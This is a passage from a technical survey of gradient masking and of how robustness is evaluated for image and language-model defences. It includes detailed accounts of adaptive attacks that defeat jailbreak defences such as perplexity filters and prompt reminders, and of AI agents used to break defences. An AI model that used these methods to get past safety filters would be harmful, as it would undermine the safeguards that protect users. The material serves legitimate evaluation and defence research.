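The second formula is a centred finite difference. In a smooth model the two slopes nearly agree when η is small, but they can differ widely if the defence contains a sudden step.

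Take again the defence that rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, and suppose that the loss simply equals the rounded brightness of one pixel. At a brightness of 0.66 the computed slope is 0, but the measured slope depends on the step:

| Step η | Loss at 0.66 + η | Loss at 0.66 − η | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

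Over longer distances the loss rises as fast as the brightness, so the useful estimate of the slope is 1. A step of 0.02 crosses the jump at 0.65 and exaggerates the slope, but it still shows that brightness affects the loss. The smallest step stays on the flat part, where both slopes are zero, so the tester misses the masking. A tester should therefore try several step sizes, including some as large as the changes an attacker would make.

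This check can miss saturation. If the classifier's confidence rounds to exactly 1 on both sides of x, the loss is zero at both points, so the measured slope is zero too. Even an accurate gradient describes the loss only near x, so an attack that follows it may get stuck before finding an adversarial input.

### Zero gradients in ballot readers

The undefended classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* show how extreme the warning signs can be. The researchers trained them to decide whether a voter had filled in a ballot bubble. They studied an attacker who tampers with the printing so that an empty bubble counts as a vote. They built the models themselves and did not test any manufacturer's machine.

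One model was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles. Its gradient was zero at the first attack step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. For one mark on which a ResNet-20 had a zero gradient, the logits were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". The wrong label's probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero, so the gradient vanished as it does in a distilled network. A similar mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong label a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. 32-bit arithmetic can represent that number, so the gradient did not vanish completely. PyTorch, the software the researchers used, also runs some calculations in a faster, less precise format, which can make zero gradients more common. Turning that format off slowed training about tenfold and did not remove the problem.

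The table shows the robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under the same iterative attack, first with the usual loss and then with the difference between the two logits. The second network's training data also included ambiguous marks.

| Training data | Loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
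| Clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | Usual | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn a blank bubble completely black, so an accuracy of 100% at that budget is not believable. The second network's accuracy under the usual loss rises with the budget, which is also suspicious. Both networks had masked gradients, but they were not equally fragile. After the researchers fixed the loss, the network trained on clear bubbles still withstood nearly every attack at 16/255, while the other failed completely at 4/255. The warning signs showed that the original figures were unreliable, but measuring each network's robustness required an attack with the fixed loss.

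The researchers believed they were the first to observe masking in classifiers without a defence, but *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) had already linked it to a training method meant to protect privacy. Masking can therefore make test results misleading even for classifiers that were not designed to resist adversarial examples.

### Replacing the gradient with noise

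Another test is to replace the gradient with random numbers. If the attack does just as well, the gradient was not helping it. *Keep It Real* applied this test to Hyperprior, the compression defence whose protection collapsed once attackers replaced its gradients. After 400 attack steps using its own gradient, at a budget of 16/255, Hyperprior kept 77.84% accuracy, barely below its 79.20% without an attack. With random noise in place of the gradient, accuracy was 76.58%, so the noise attack was slightly more effective.

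Comparing several sources of gradients supports the same conclusion. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for Hyperprior and for CRDR, a compression model that can fill in realistic detail when reconstructing an image.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| From the classifier alone, unaware of the defence | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| Through the real defence | 78.84% | 35.88% |
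| By treating the defence as if it did nothing | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| From a network trained to imitate the defence | 0.98% | 47.62% |

An attacker who doesn't know that Hyperprior is there does much better than one who computes gradients through it. With CRDR, having the real gradients helps the attacker, as it should.

However, these attacks on CRDR took only ten steps. On a smaller set of images, its accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400. The last 200 steps lowered it by less than one percentage point, which suggests that this kind of attack had nearly reached its limit. A defence with usable gradients can therefore look almost twice as robust as it is if the tester stops too soon. CRDR's gradients are also imperfect, since the loss around an image varied about six times as much with the defence as without it, at both low and high realism.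 The researchers concluded that realism improves robustness without adding to the masking, but this does not rule out masking in the defence itself.

### Defences that pass the checks

Some designers now publish such checks with their results. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposes placing four small trained filters in front of an image classifier and choosing one at random for each run. The filters are trained so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which makes it hard to find a change that works against all four. With a vision transformer, a type of image network, the defence kept 56.74% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at a budget of 4/255, compared with 80.48% without an attack.

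To rule out masking, Guesmi and Shafique measured the gradient's length, which had a median of 1.67 and was neither vanishing nor exploding. They also compared computed and measured slopes in ten random directions per image. The median mismatch ranged from 0.005 to 0.008 depending on the step size, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative.

The mismatch is small only because the slopes are small. An image for this network consists of 150,528 numbers, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical slope along it is the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions:

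1.67 / √150,528 ≈ 0.004

An all-zero gradient would therefore have produced a mismatch of about 0.004, no worse than the published one. Measuring along the gradient itself would be a much stricter test, because the slope there should be 1.67.

The two researchers also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth surface. But the plot covers only about 1/500 of the distance that an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move from the image, and most surfaces look smooth at that scale.

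Their most informative check concerns the number of random runs that the attacker averages at each step. These are the robust accuracies for the vision transformer:

| Budget | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

DRIFT's main results average the attacker's gradient over five runs. At 4/255, averaging over 20 runs removes a third of the reported robustness, and accuracy is still falling. Some of the protection therefore comes from noise in the attacker's gradient. DRIFT chooses among only four filters, so an attacker who has the weights could run all of them at every step and compute the average exactly. DRIFT may still make the classifier more robust, but 56.74% overestimates how much.

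Accuracy in every column of this table falls as the budget grows, so a tester who used only five runs would see nothing suspicious. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned about this problem in defences that add random noise. Researchers had commonly taken the absence of five warning signs as sufficient proof that a defence did not depend on masking. Popovic and colleagues presented a defence that passes this test even though its robustness comes mainly from masking.

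This can happen because the checklist mostly compares attacks with one another. Noise may weaken a one-step attack and an iterative attack by similar amounts, so the iterative attack still does better. An attack with an unlimited budget may still succeed every time, and random search may still find nothing. The results are then in the right order, although all the accuracies are too high. The checklist is still worth running because a failure is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it can't replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

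### Masking gradients on purpose

Masking may be worth using deliberately, although designers usually regard it as a mistake. Many companies offer a model only through an online service. An attacker who doesn't have the weights must learn from the model's answers, and the company can charge for queries or limit them. If masking makes an attack need more queries than the company allows, it protects the model even though the adversarial examples remain.

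Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, designed a defence for this situation. The attacks they wanted to stop watch the gap between the two highest probabilities:

f(x) = probability of the top label − probability of the runner-up

The attacker tries small changes to the image and keeps those that reduce the gap f. The defence leaves the classifier unchanged but alters the probabilities it returns, so the attacker sees a different gap, f̃. The alterations minimise the inner product of the two gradients, ∇f · ∇f̃, while limiting the distortion and keeping the same top label. For example, a change that lowers the true gap from 0.40 to 0.38 might appear to raise it from 0.35 to 0.36, so the attacker would discard the change. The same image always gets the same probabilities, so averaging repeated queries does not help.

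Javeri and colleagues tested four attacks that read these scores, with at most 1,000 queries per image. One of them, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. Against the version with a per-pixel limit, the defence cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, it cut the rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, although an earlier defence did better there, at 26.74%. The defence they tested never changes the top label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But it adds about 15% to the running time, and on ImageNet it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between labels, which is a real drawback for anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

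These tests support only the claim that the defence hinders several attacks that read scores and stop after 1,000 queries. An attacker who looks only at the top label faces the undefended model, because the defence doesn't change the labels. Label-only attacks often need more queries, but the substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues succeeded with 800 on Amazon's digit classifier. Javeri and colleagues excluded both kinds of attack from their scope.

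Their two adaptive attacks were also weak. One averages ten answers to the same query, which does not help against a defence that always gives the same answer. The other reverses direction when progress stalls. It succeeded on 30.12% of images, less than the 33.83% the ordinary attack achieved on the same model, although an attack tailored to the defence should do better.

It is also unclear what an attacker with more time could achieve. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction indicated by the altered scores differed from the original direction by only 25° to 28° on average. At 27°, the theorem in the same work implies that an attacker trying very small random changes would misjudge about 15% of them, so most decisions would still be correct. However, the successful Square attacks with a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10 needed only 11 queries on average, which suggests that many of the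 failed ones were stuck and would have needed a different method, not just more time.

Athalye and colleagues give a defence no credit for slowing an attacker down. Relying on a query limit is easier to justify, because the company can enforce it, at least for each account. The protection depends on that limit and on the attacker's choice of method, and it disappears if someone obtains the weights.

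### Letting AI agents attack the defence

Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work on 75 implementations of image defences. 24 came from a Google self-study course, which presents defences in clean, simple code, and the other 51 were research code from 46 papers. An agent counted as breaking a defence if it reduced the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its level without an attack.

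The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close to Opus 4 on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the research defences, so results on the exercises' tidy code were a poor predictor of results on real research code.

An earlier version of the study shows where the agents failed. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got this far with the 51 research defences:

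| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working iterative attack | 11 |

Most failures came from difficulties with the code. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Gradient masking caused others. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gave no useful direction. When an iterative attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

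The published scores date from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because agents have improved a great deal since. Even in mid-2025, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so designers can afford to have an agent attack a defence before they publish it. An agent's failure would still be weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may have failed to run the code.

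## Does gradient masking occur in defences for language models?

Most of the evidence on gradient masking comes from images. In text, gradient attacks are weak even on a language model with no defence, so when one fails against a defence, the tester also has to rule out that the attack was simply too weak. Most deterministic defences tested so far failed once testers stopped relying on gradients. Defences that add randomness still look strong, probably in part because the randomness obstructs the search for adversarial inputs.

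### Why gradients are a poorer guide in text

A language model first converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for these numbers. Since tokens are discrete, it can only suggest swapping one token for another, by predicting what each swap would do:

predicted change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

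People attacking language models usually choose the output they want and try to lower the loss for it. As a simple example, suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0. The loss there is 1 and the gradient is −2.

| New position | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no token here) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 |

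The prediction is accurate for a tiny step, such as an attack on an image can take. But the gradient predicts a lower loss for the token at 3, which actually quadruples the loss, than for the token at 0.8, which almost removes it. No defence has masked the gradient here. It is correct, but it describes the loss only close to the current token, where there are no other tokens. An undefended language model can therefore show one of the warning signs of masking, which is that random search finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses.

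Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often attacks on a language model miss adversarial inputs that are known to exist. They used GPT-2, a small early language model, and short openings taken from Wikipedia. They tried up to a million token sequences in front of each opening and recorded which ones made the model continue with a very rare token. An attack passed a test if it found any sequence that produced the same rare token, so brute force passed every test by construction. The better of two gradient-guided attacks passed 11.1% of the tests and the other passed 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. The failure of these attacks was therefore not evidence that a model was robust.

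Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. One of them, Mini GPT-4, converts a picture into embeddings and passes them to a language model called Vicuna. The better text attack had made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of attempts. Ordinary gradient descent on the pixels succeeded every time against Mini GPT-4 and the two other systems they tried. This did not prove that a text with the same effect existed, because a picture can produce embeddings that match no token. The researchers conjectured that stronger text attacks would find such a text, and later attacks did get past Vicuna's safety training with text alone.

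Gradients have remained a weak guide for finding attacks on language models since then. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe optimisation over text as "extremely inefficient and close to random search", and observe that human experts often find better attacks than any algorithm. On images, algorithms had always found better attacks than people did, so a tester could run one and roughly trust the result.

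Some language models also have masked gradients in the strict sense. Developers often quantise a model, or round its numbers, so that it runs on a phone or another small device. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient attacks fail when the model rounds the values it computes from the input. Rounding only the weights leaves the slopes intact. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the failure of gradient attacks gives a false sense of security. An attacker can still attack a full-precision copy and rely on the attack transferring to the quantised model.

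### A filter that seemed to hold

Automated attacks on text tend to produce gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter therefore let all of those requests through and was meant only to catch the strings that an attack adds to them. It caught practically all of these strings on five models.

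They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and made low perplexity part of the attack's objective. The attack could not achieve both aims. As they put more weight on low perplexity, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with nothing added. A stricter filter that checked ten tokens at a time stopped 80% of the attack strings at the highest weight at which the attack still worked at all.

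An image defence of this kind would have been expected to fail quickly, but Jain and colleagues did not conclude that text is safer. They wrote that the filter succeeded against "currently available optimizers" and left open whether better ones would break it. Averaged over the five models, the simple version of the filter also flagged 6% of harmless prompts and the stricter version 9%, which is too many for a filter that blocks whatever it flags.

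### Testing the defence and the model together

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They used three small open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) and 50 requests from AdvBench, to which the attacker could add 20 tokens. They measured robustness as the share of responses that contained a standard refusal phrase.

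Four of the defences were deterministic, so they always treated the same input the same way. One was a perplexity filter, and the other three added text to the prompt: examples of refusals, a reminder to behave responsibly, or a protective passage produced by an optimiser. Three more defences changed the input at random before the model processed it. The table shows robustness for Llama-3-8B, first when the attacker prepared the added tokens on the undefended model, then when the attacker searched for them against the model and its defence together.

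| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder | 98% | 0% |
| Optimised protective text | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random token masking | 100% | 80% |
| Random character changes (SmoothLLM) | – | 64% |

The other two models gave similar results. Among the deterministic defences, the only figure above zero was 2%, for the optimised text on Llama-2-7B.

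A robustness of 0% is less serious than it sounds, because the test checked only for refusal phrases, so a vague or useless answer counted as a success for the attacker. The attacker also had all the weights, which users of a hosted service do not. Chen and colleagues accept that the defences may still help against less informed attackers, though this help is unreliable. With the perplexity filter, Vicuna's robustness ranged from 24% to 98% across attacks that did not take the filter into account.

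The collapse also occurs beyond these models and prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published language-model defences with attacks adapted to each, and most of the defences failed in over 90% of attempts.

### How a weak test creates apparent robustness

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find out which parts mattered. They used Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter and ran each version with three random seeds. Every version used at most 100 steps and 512 candidates per step. The percentages are attack success rates.

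| Version of the test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without gradients | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Search guided by gradients | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Different tokens in search and final test | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Filter left out of the search | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |

Using gradients halved the success rate, although it required more computation at every step. The gradient version did worse with all three seeds, but its results ranged from 4% to 82%, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

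The third row comes from a fault that has no counterpart in images. A search works with a list of tokens, but the model receives text and splits it into tokens again. If the search chooses "sun" and "flower" as separate tokens, the text reads "sunflower", which the model may treat as a single token. The final test then uses a different input from the one the search found. A tester who overlooked this would have reported a robustness of 90.7% for a system whose robustness was at most 12.0%. With up to 500 steps, the search without gradients lowered the measured robustness to 0.7%.

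It is unclear how much of the difficulty with gradients is due to the defence. A perplexity filter either passes a text or blocks it, so its output provides no useful gradient, as with the shattered gradients of thermometer encoding. But gradients work poorly on text even without a defence, and the experiment did not include the same comparison on an undefended model. The experiment does show that testing with a gradient attack can make this defence look far stronger than it is, which is the practical danger of masking, whatever the cause.

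### Randomised defences

The three randomised defences kept 62% to 88% robustness across the three models. Two of them alter each token with 25% probability, by masking it or replacing it with a random one, and then have another model repair the text. The third, SmoothLLM, changes random characters. The tokens an attack adds rarely survive these changes, while the repair model can often restore an ordinary sentence.

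Chen and colleagues do not accept these figures as evidence of real robustness. Their search was designed for deterministic defences, and against the randomised ones it did not converge reliably within 1,000 steps. The same candidate may do well in one run and badly in the next, so the search can't identify which changes help. Chen and colleagues also suspect that masking scored higher than SmoothLLM only because its greater randomness makes it harder to test.

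Another of their arguments is less convincing. They point out that 20 tokens are enough to add a sentence asking the system not to answer, and that their detector then classifies a harmful request as safe. This shows that a detector's decision is easy to change. However, the figures of 62% to 88% measure refusals, and a model that obeyed the added sentence would refuse, so the example would count as a success for the defence.

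The stronger reason to doubt the high figures is that attackers reduced similar image defences to 0% by averaging over the randomness. Averaging is slow for text. The 100-step search took about 11 minutes per request against the perplexity filter, and averaging every candidate over ten runs would take nearly two hours if the time rose in proportion. Until someone runs such a search, the high figures show only that this particular attack failed.

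### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain one. The defender makes many noisy copies of an input x, runs a detector on each, and uses the average result:

g(x) = the share of noisy copies of x that the detector flags

The smoothed detector flags x if g(x) reaches a threshold, τ. The guarantee is easiest to see when the noise masks each token independently with probability β. Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens of x to make x′. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all the replaced tokens, and what remains is the same as it would be for x. In the other cases the detector might do anything, so the defender assumes the worst, namely that it flagged every one of those copies of x and flags none of those of x′. This gives

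g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

For a detector that flags 99.5% of the noisy copies of a harmful request, with β = 0.1, the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Tokens replaced | Chance that the noise masks them all | Guaranteed minimum of g(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | none |

The certified radius is the largest number of replaced tokens for which the minimum is still at least τ. In this example, the radius is 1 when τ is 5% and 2 when τ is 0.1%.

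Useful radii therefore require a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues used 0.0046%, so their detector flags a message if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose this value by testing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set, and the detector flagged none of the prompts. Because the same prompts were used to set the threshold, this result does not establish a false positive rate for new messages. A higher threshold would make the detector less likely to flag harmless messages but would weaken the guarantee. In a comparison with three detectors and masking noise, the average radius was 1.64 tokens at the chosen threshold, 0.89 at a threshold of 1%, and zero at 10%.

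With GPT-4o as the detector and noise that replaced 10% of tokens at random, the average certified radius was 2.02. On average, then, an attacker cannot make the smoothed detector miss one of these requests by replacing any two tokens. The requests are short, and the researchers estimated by hand that an attacker could replace only 2.12 tokens on average before a request might stop being harmful. The gap is wider for longer texts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, while the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with this kind of noise reached only 6.62.

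The other headline result, an average radius of 6.41, is for Llama-3-8B with 25% noise and a more restricted attacker. The researchers added padding to the end of each request and let the attacker replace tokens only after the first ten. This makes detection much easier because the opening of the request always stays intact. When the attacker could replace any token, the same detector with the same noise had an average radius of 1.06.

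Neither radius covers inserted or deleted tokens. The guarantee is also statistical, since nobody can compute g(x) exactly. The researchers estimated it from a million noisy copies of each request and used a lower limit that holds with 99% confidence. The full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. To get the same protection, a service would have to run its detector tens of thousands of times on every message, because a few copies aren't enough to test against a threshold as small as 0.0046%.

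### How far apart the bounds remain

The true robustness of a system lies between what a certificate proves and what the best attack leaves standing:

share of requests certified ≤ true robustness ≤ share of requests that survive the attack

If an attack breaks 30 requests out of 100 and a certificate covers 20 of the others, the defence is robust on between 20% and 70% of requests. Better attacks and certificates can only narrow this range. For most of the deterministic defences, the attack breaks every request, so the true figure is 0%.

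For the randomised defences, the upper and lower bounds on robustness are far apart. Llama-3-8B with random masking kept 80% robustness when the attacker added 20 tokens. At the same noise level and the chosen threshold, the masking certificate cannot cover more than seven tokens, even for a detector that flags every noisy copy, so the lower bound for 20 tokens is 0%. The attack results count a model's refusals after an attacker has added tokens, while the certificates concern a detector's decisions after an attacker has replaced tokens, and Chen and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable.

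The upper bound will probably come down first. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) found in *Claudini* that an AI agent could improve the attack algorithms that researchers use in such tests. Raising the lower bound is harder because the formula for masking is already the best possible for anyone who knows only g(x). For any value of g(x), some imaginable detector would do exactly as badly as the formula allows. A stronger guarantee would need more information about the detector, such as how it responds to several related inputs.

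## Do adversarial images have features that a detector can find?

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, and researchers turned to detection, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag an image as altered, so that the system can reject it, without identifying what the image shows. Researchers hoped that any change able to fool a classifier would also make the image statistically unusual, either in its pixels or in how the network responds to it.

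Researchers have found many features that detectors can use to identify adversarial images, but most were specific to a particular attack or dataset. Attackers who knew about a detector could usually avoid the feature it relied on.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, all published within about a year.

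Three of the detectors are second classifiers, neural networks that learn to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their designers left each network to find a distinguishing feature itself, either in the image or in the original classifier's inner layers.

Three more detectors use principal components, which are patterns that add up to an image, ordered from most to least variable across the training images. One looks for a large contribution from the last patterns, which add little to ordinary images. Another discards those patterns before classifying, and a third applies the same analysis to the network's inner layers.

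Two detectors use other statistical tests. One checks whether a batch of suspect images comes from the same distribution as a batch of ordinary ones. The other, kernel density estimation, measures how close an image lies to training images with the same label, using the output h of the network's last hidden layer:

density(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over the training images s with that label

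Here σ sets how quickly the score fades with distance, and a low density counts as suspicious.

The remaining two assume that a wrong label changes easily when the image or the network is altered. One blurs the image slightly before classifying it. The other runs the network 30 times, each time with randomly chosen neurons switched off (a technique called dropout), and flags the image if the answers disagree.

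The tests covered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its weights or exact training data.

The table gives the results for the first two. Distortion is the average Euclidean distance between original images and their adversarial versions. On an unprotected digit classifier, it was 2.05. The digits are from MNIST and the photographs are from CIFAR-10.

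| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label for adversarial images | Digits: 98.5% caught. Photographs: 70% caught with 40% false positives | Digits: distortion 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the image | Digits: 98% caught. Photographs: as above | Digits: distortion 2.31 |
| Separate network reading inner layers | Photographs: 81% caught with 28% false positives | Photographs: distortion up 34%, still invisible |
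| Use of the last components | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Attacker leaves those components alone |
| First components only | – | Digits: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers | Digits: 62% caught with 37% false positives | – |
| Comparing batches of images | Finds no difference | – |
| Kernel density | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Digits: distortion 3.81 |
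| Dropout | Digits: 75% caught. Photographs: 95% caught | Digits: distortion 3.68. Photographs: about five times the usual distortion |
| Blurring | Digits: corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in distortion |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, mainly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. For example, the network that used inner layers as input caught 99% of examples made with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against an attacker who knew about them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

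Keeping the detector's weights secret made little difference. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute detector on other data, then use images that fool the substitute against the real detector. For the detector with the extra label, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training images and the defender the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the defence, and the defence raised the distortion only from 5.1 to 5.3. For kernel density estimation, 5% of the training data was enough to build a working substitute.

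The detector based on the last principal components used a feature that looked convincing on MNIST but depended on the images' empty borders. MNIST's handwritten digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 components consist almost entirely of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Ordinary attacks change the border slightly because they aren't designed to avoid it, and the detector picks up the change. The difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared on photographs, which have no empty border.

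### From 98.5% to nothing

The detector with the extra label had the best result on digits against an unaware attacker, and its construction explains why it then failed completely. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier and makes an adversarial example from every training image. The defender then trains a new classifier on the original images, labeled with the usual ten classes, and the adversarial examples, all given an eleventh label, "adversarial".

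The new classifier recognised 98.5% of the adversarial images aimed at the old one, including those made from images it had never seen, but every attack aimed at the new classifier succeeded. The average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, that would change each pixel by about 8.1% of the range from black to white instead of 7.3%.

The detector had learned to recognise the adversarial examples of one network. Training the detector produced a different network with its own adversarial examples, which were not in the training data.

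### How the wrong loss function flatters a detector

An informed attacker has two goals, to fool the classifier and to get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner often merged them by treating the whole system as one classifier with an extra label, whose score is

score of the extra label = (1 + D(x)) × the largest ordinary logit

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. If the largest ordinary logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An attack that makes this combined classifier choose a wrong ordinary label has achieved both goals.

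This worked on the second classifiers but not on dropout. That detector measures disagreement between runs, where p is the list of probabilities that one run produces:

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

With two labels, runs that all return (1, 0) give U = 0. If half return (0, 1) instead, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flagged any input with U above 0.02. When the researchers replaced D with U − 0.02, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

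They traced the failure to the use of probabilities instead of logits, a choice that had also hindered attacks on distilled networks. The size of U varies so widely that no fixed weight balances it against the attacker's other aims. The solution was to leave U out of the loss. Instead, the attacker fixes several random versions of the network and adds up the ordinary logit loss over all of them. If every version confidently gives the same wrong label, the detector finds no disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

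The first attack failed because the detector's score was a poor guide for it, and this made the defence look stronger than it was, as gradient masking does. Dropout did better than the other detectors on photographs, where it increased the distortion needed fivefold, but the changes were still invisible.

An attack can also fail when both gradients are accurate. The usual approach minimises a weighted sum:

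loss for the classifier + λ · detector score

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, showed that optimizing a weighted sum of the classifier loss and the detector score can waste the perturbation budget. An attack can keep improving the sum by pushing the detector score far below the threshold, even if the classifier still gives the right label. A weight λ that works early in the search may also be wrong later.

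They proposed working on one goal at a time. The attacker changes the image until the classifier makes the desired mistake, then works on lowering the detector score, and returns to the classifier whenever the mistake is lost. In a second version, each step leaves out the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (3, 1), and the best direction for lowering the detector score is (−1, 0). A full step along (3, 1) would make detection more likely. Removing the part along the detector's direction leaves (0, 1), which still helps fool the classifier and, for a small step, doesn't change the detector score.

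They used these methods to attack four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives attack success rates at a budget of 0.01, with each detector set to flag 5% of harmless images.

| Detector | Feature | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Resemblance to patterns planted in the network as bait | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activity in inner layers | at most 13% | 83% |
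| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Labels that change when the decision boundary moves | at most 9% | 93% |
| SPAM | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% |

At 0.031, the attack succeeded every time against all four. For SPAM, the researchers replaced the original final stage, which had no usable gradient, with a small neural network trained on the same pixel features. That result is therefore better evidence about the features than about the original detector.

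### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The detection method in the 2018 conference case study measures how an image's neighbours are spaced. It takes a batch of ordinary images and computes the distances r₁ to rₖ from the suspect image to its k nearest neighbours, based on the activity in one layer of the network:

LID(x) = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ) for i = 1 to k]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a value of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value means that many neighbours are at nearly the same distance and few are close by. The designers found that adversarial images had higher values than ordinary ones, and trained a detector on the values from every layer.

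They also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID value to the loss. It never succeeded, even with no limit on the distortion, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient is based on the distances to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient points the wrong way.

Athalye and colleagues beat the detector without needing a better gradient. They ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. A high LID value was therefore a feature of adversarial examples that barely cross the boundary between two labels, the kind that many attacks produce by default.

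### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Designers now attack their own detectors more often, and some of these detectors stop a substantial share of informed attacks. No image detector has yet been shown to stop nearly all such attacks by itself while rarely flagging harmless images.

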